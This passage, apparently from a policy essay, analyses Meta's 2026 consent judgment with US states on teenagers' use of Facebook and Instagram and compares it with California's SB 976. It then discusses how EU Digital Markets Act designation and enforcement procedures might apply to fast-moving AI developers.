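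Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment between Meta and the states on 26 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. The states had sued over features they said drove children to use Facebook and Instagram compulsively, and the trial had begun eight days earlier. Meta has six months to change its products.

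The settlement terms summarised in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) are much more specific than those of a typical feed law. For example, Meta must block notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

The term closest to the feed laws gives users under 18 the option of a non-personalised feed. The press release describes this feed as one that doesn't use an algorithm to target teenagers with content "aimed to keep them endlessly scrolling". That wording would make a poor legal definition, because Meta could argue that it aims its algorithm at something else. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) describes the option more usefully as a chronological feed, which an auditor can check by comparing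 the order of the posts with their posting times. EPIC also explains that teenagers can turn off autoplay, and that parents can make either choice the default.

| | California's SB 976 | Meta's consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any that offers an addictive feed as a significant part of its service | Meta |
| A minor's usual feed | Not personalised unless a parent consents | Personalised unless the teenager or a parent changes it |
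| Default time limit | One hour a day on the personalised feed, if a parent has allowed it | Two hours a day on Meta's platforms |
| Notifications | Restrictions blocked by a court | Blocked by default at night and during school |
| Like counts | Restrictions blocked by a court | Hidden by default |
| Outside check | Annual figures, blocked by a court | Independent auditor for five years |

The last three rows show an advantage of negotiation. A company can agree to restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose on it.

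In return, the states accepted a weaker rule on the feed. Only a parent can lift the time limit, but the personalised feed stays on by default. Since most people keep default settings, the judgment will probably do more to limit time than to change what teenagers see. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes the related criticism that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and therefore designs its products to hold young people's attention. The time limit restricts how much of that attention Meta can sell, but only for teenagers who would otherwise spend more than two hours a day on those products. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, observes that settlements involve compromise and rarely satisfy advocacy groups.

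The time limit is hard to avoid by redesigning the product, because it covers all time on Meta's platforms and not just time in the feed. Meta wouldn't avoid it by adding a chat function to Instagram or by replacing users' videos with AI-generated ones, though the second change might take a feed outside SB 976.

The auditor may also make it harder for Meta to comply only minimally. It will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Auditors under the Digital Services Act had to decide what "easily accessible" meant without official guidance, whereas an auditor of this judgment can check whether Instagram locked a teenager out after two hours. But the audits last five years, while Meta's payments to the states run for ten.

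#### Terms that depend on rivals

Some of the terms become stricter if other platforms accept similar ones. The daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would grow from six hours (midnight to 6 a.m.) to nine (10 p.m. to 7 a.m.). Scientific American reported that Meta will also pay a further $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok both agree to one-hour limits, a night-time mode and age verification, and match that payment. EPIC puts the conditional part of the money at roughly 30% of the total.

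These terms address a weakness of rules that bind one company. If a teenager reaches her limit on Instagram and opens TikTok, the limit has moved her time elsewhere without reducing it. Meta (2026) made this argument when it called on both rivals to adopt the same measures, though it also has a commercial interest in their doing so.

The drawback is that TikTok and YouTube can keep Meta's limits looser by refusing to join, which saves each of them $5.3 billion, but the threat of similar lawsuits gives them a reason to agree. A consent judgment also binds only its parties, so it would not cover a new app that became popular with teenagers next year. A statute would cover that app as soon as it met the definition.

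### Notice, discretion and delay

Open-ended clauses make it harder for a company to know whether the law covers it. An AI developer at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP can be sure that it is below the European threshold, but not that the Commission won't subject it to the heavier duties anyway. Designation reduces this unfairness, because the company learns that it is covered before those duties apply. Under the Digital Markets Act, a designated company has six months to comply. The companies in Arkansas had no such warning and would have had to work out what "primary purpose" meant under threat of criminal penalties.

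The Commission can also tell a particular gatekeeper what it must do. In January 2026, it opened two proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' services work with Android and how it must share its search data, possibly including with AI chatbot providers. Such a proceeding turns a standard into a rule for one company, and the Commission need not find a breach first. A gatekeeper can also request one, which partly answers the complaint about uncertainty.

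A power to designate companies that fall below the numerical thresholds is harder to defend than the thresholds themselves, because it would make it easier to hide the targeting of companies from certain places. Gatekeepers and their trade associations told the Commission that even the thresholds may be arbitrary and designed for such targeting. All seven designated gatekeepers have their headquarters outside the EU, but this is weak evidence of targeting because few European companies run platforms of that size. The main safeguard is that officials must give reasons that a court can review. In a case brought by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, the General Court largely endorsed the Commission's handling of rebuttals. ByteDance has appealed.

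If a US state copied the European approach for feeds, advance notice would answer only half of a vagueness challenge, which can also rest on arbitrary enforcement. An official who could name individual social networks without firm criteria might also appear to be choosing among speakers. That risk is smaller for AI laws that regulate security or testing.

These procedures are all slow. If the Commission takes the full 12 months it allowed for the cloud investigations and then designates Amazon or Microsoft, the duties will begin about 18 months after the investigations started. Some respondents to the review wanted the Commission to look at less than three years of user numbers, because AI services grow fast. The Act already lets the Commission impose lighter duties on a company that will foreseeably become entrenched, but by April 2026 it had never done so.

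An AI developer could replace its best model while officials were still investigating it. The Commission could move faster with AI than it did with iPadOS, because it can test a model as soon as the model is available and doesn't need to study how businesses depend on it. But the whack-a-mole comparison in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) still fits the wider problem, because a regulator that has to investigate each new model separately will always start after the developer does.
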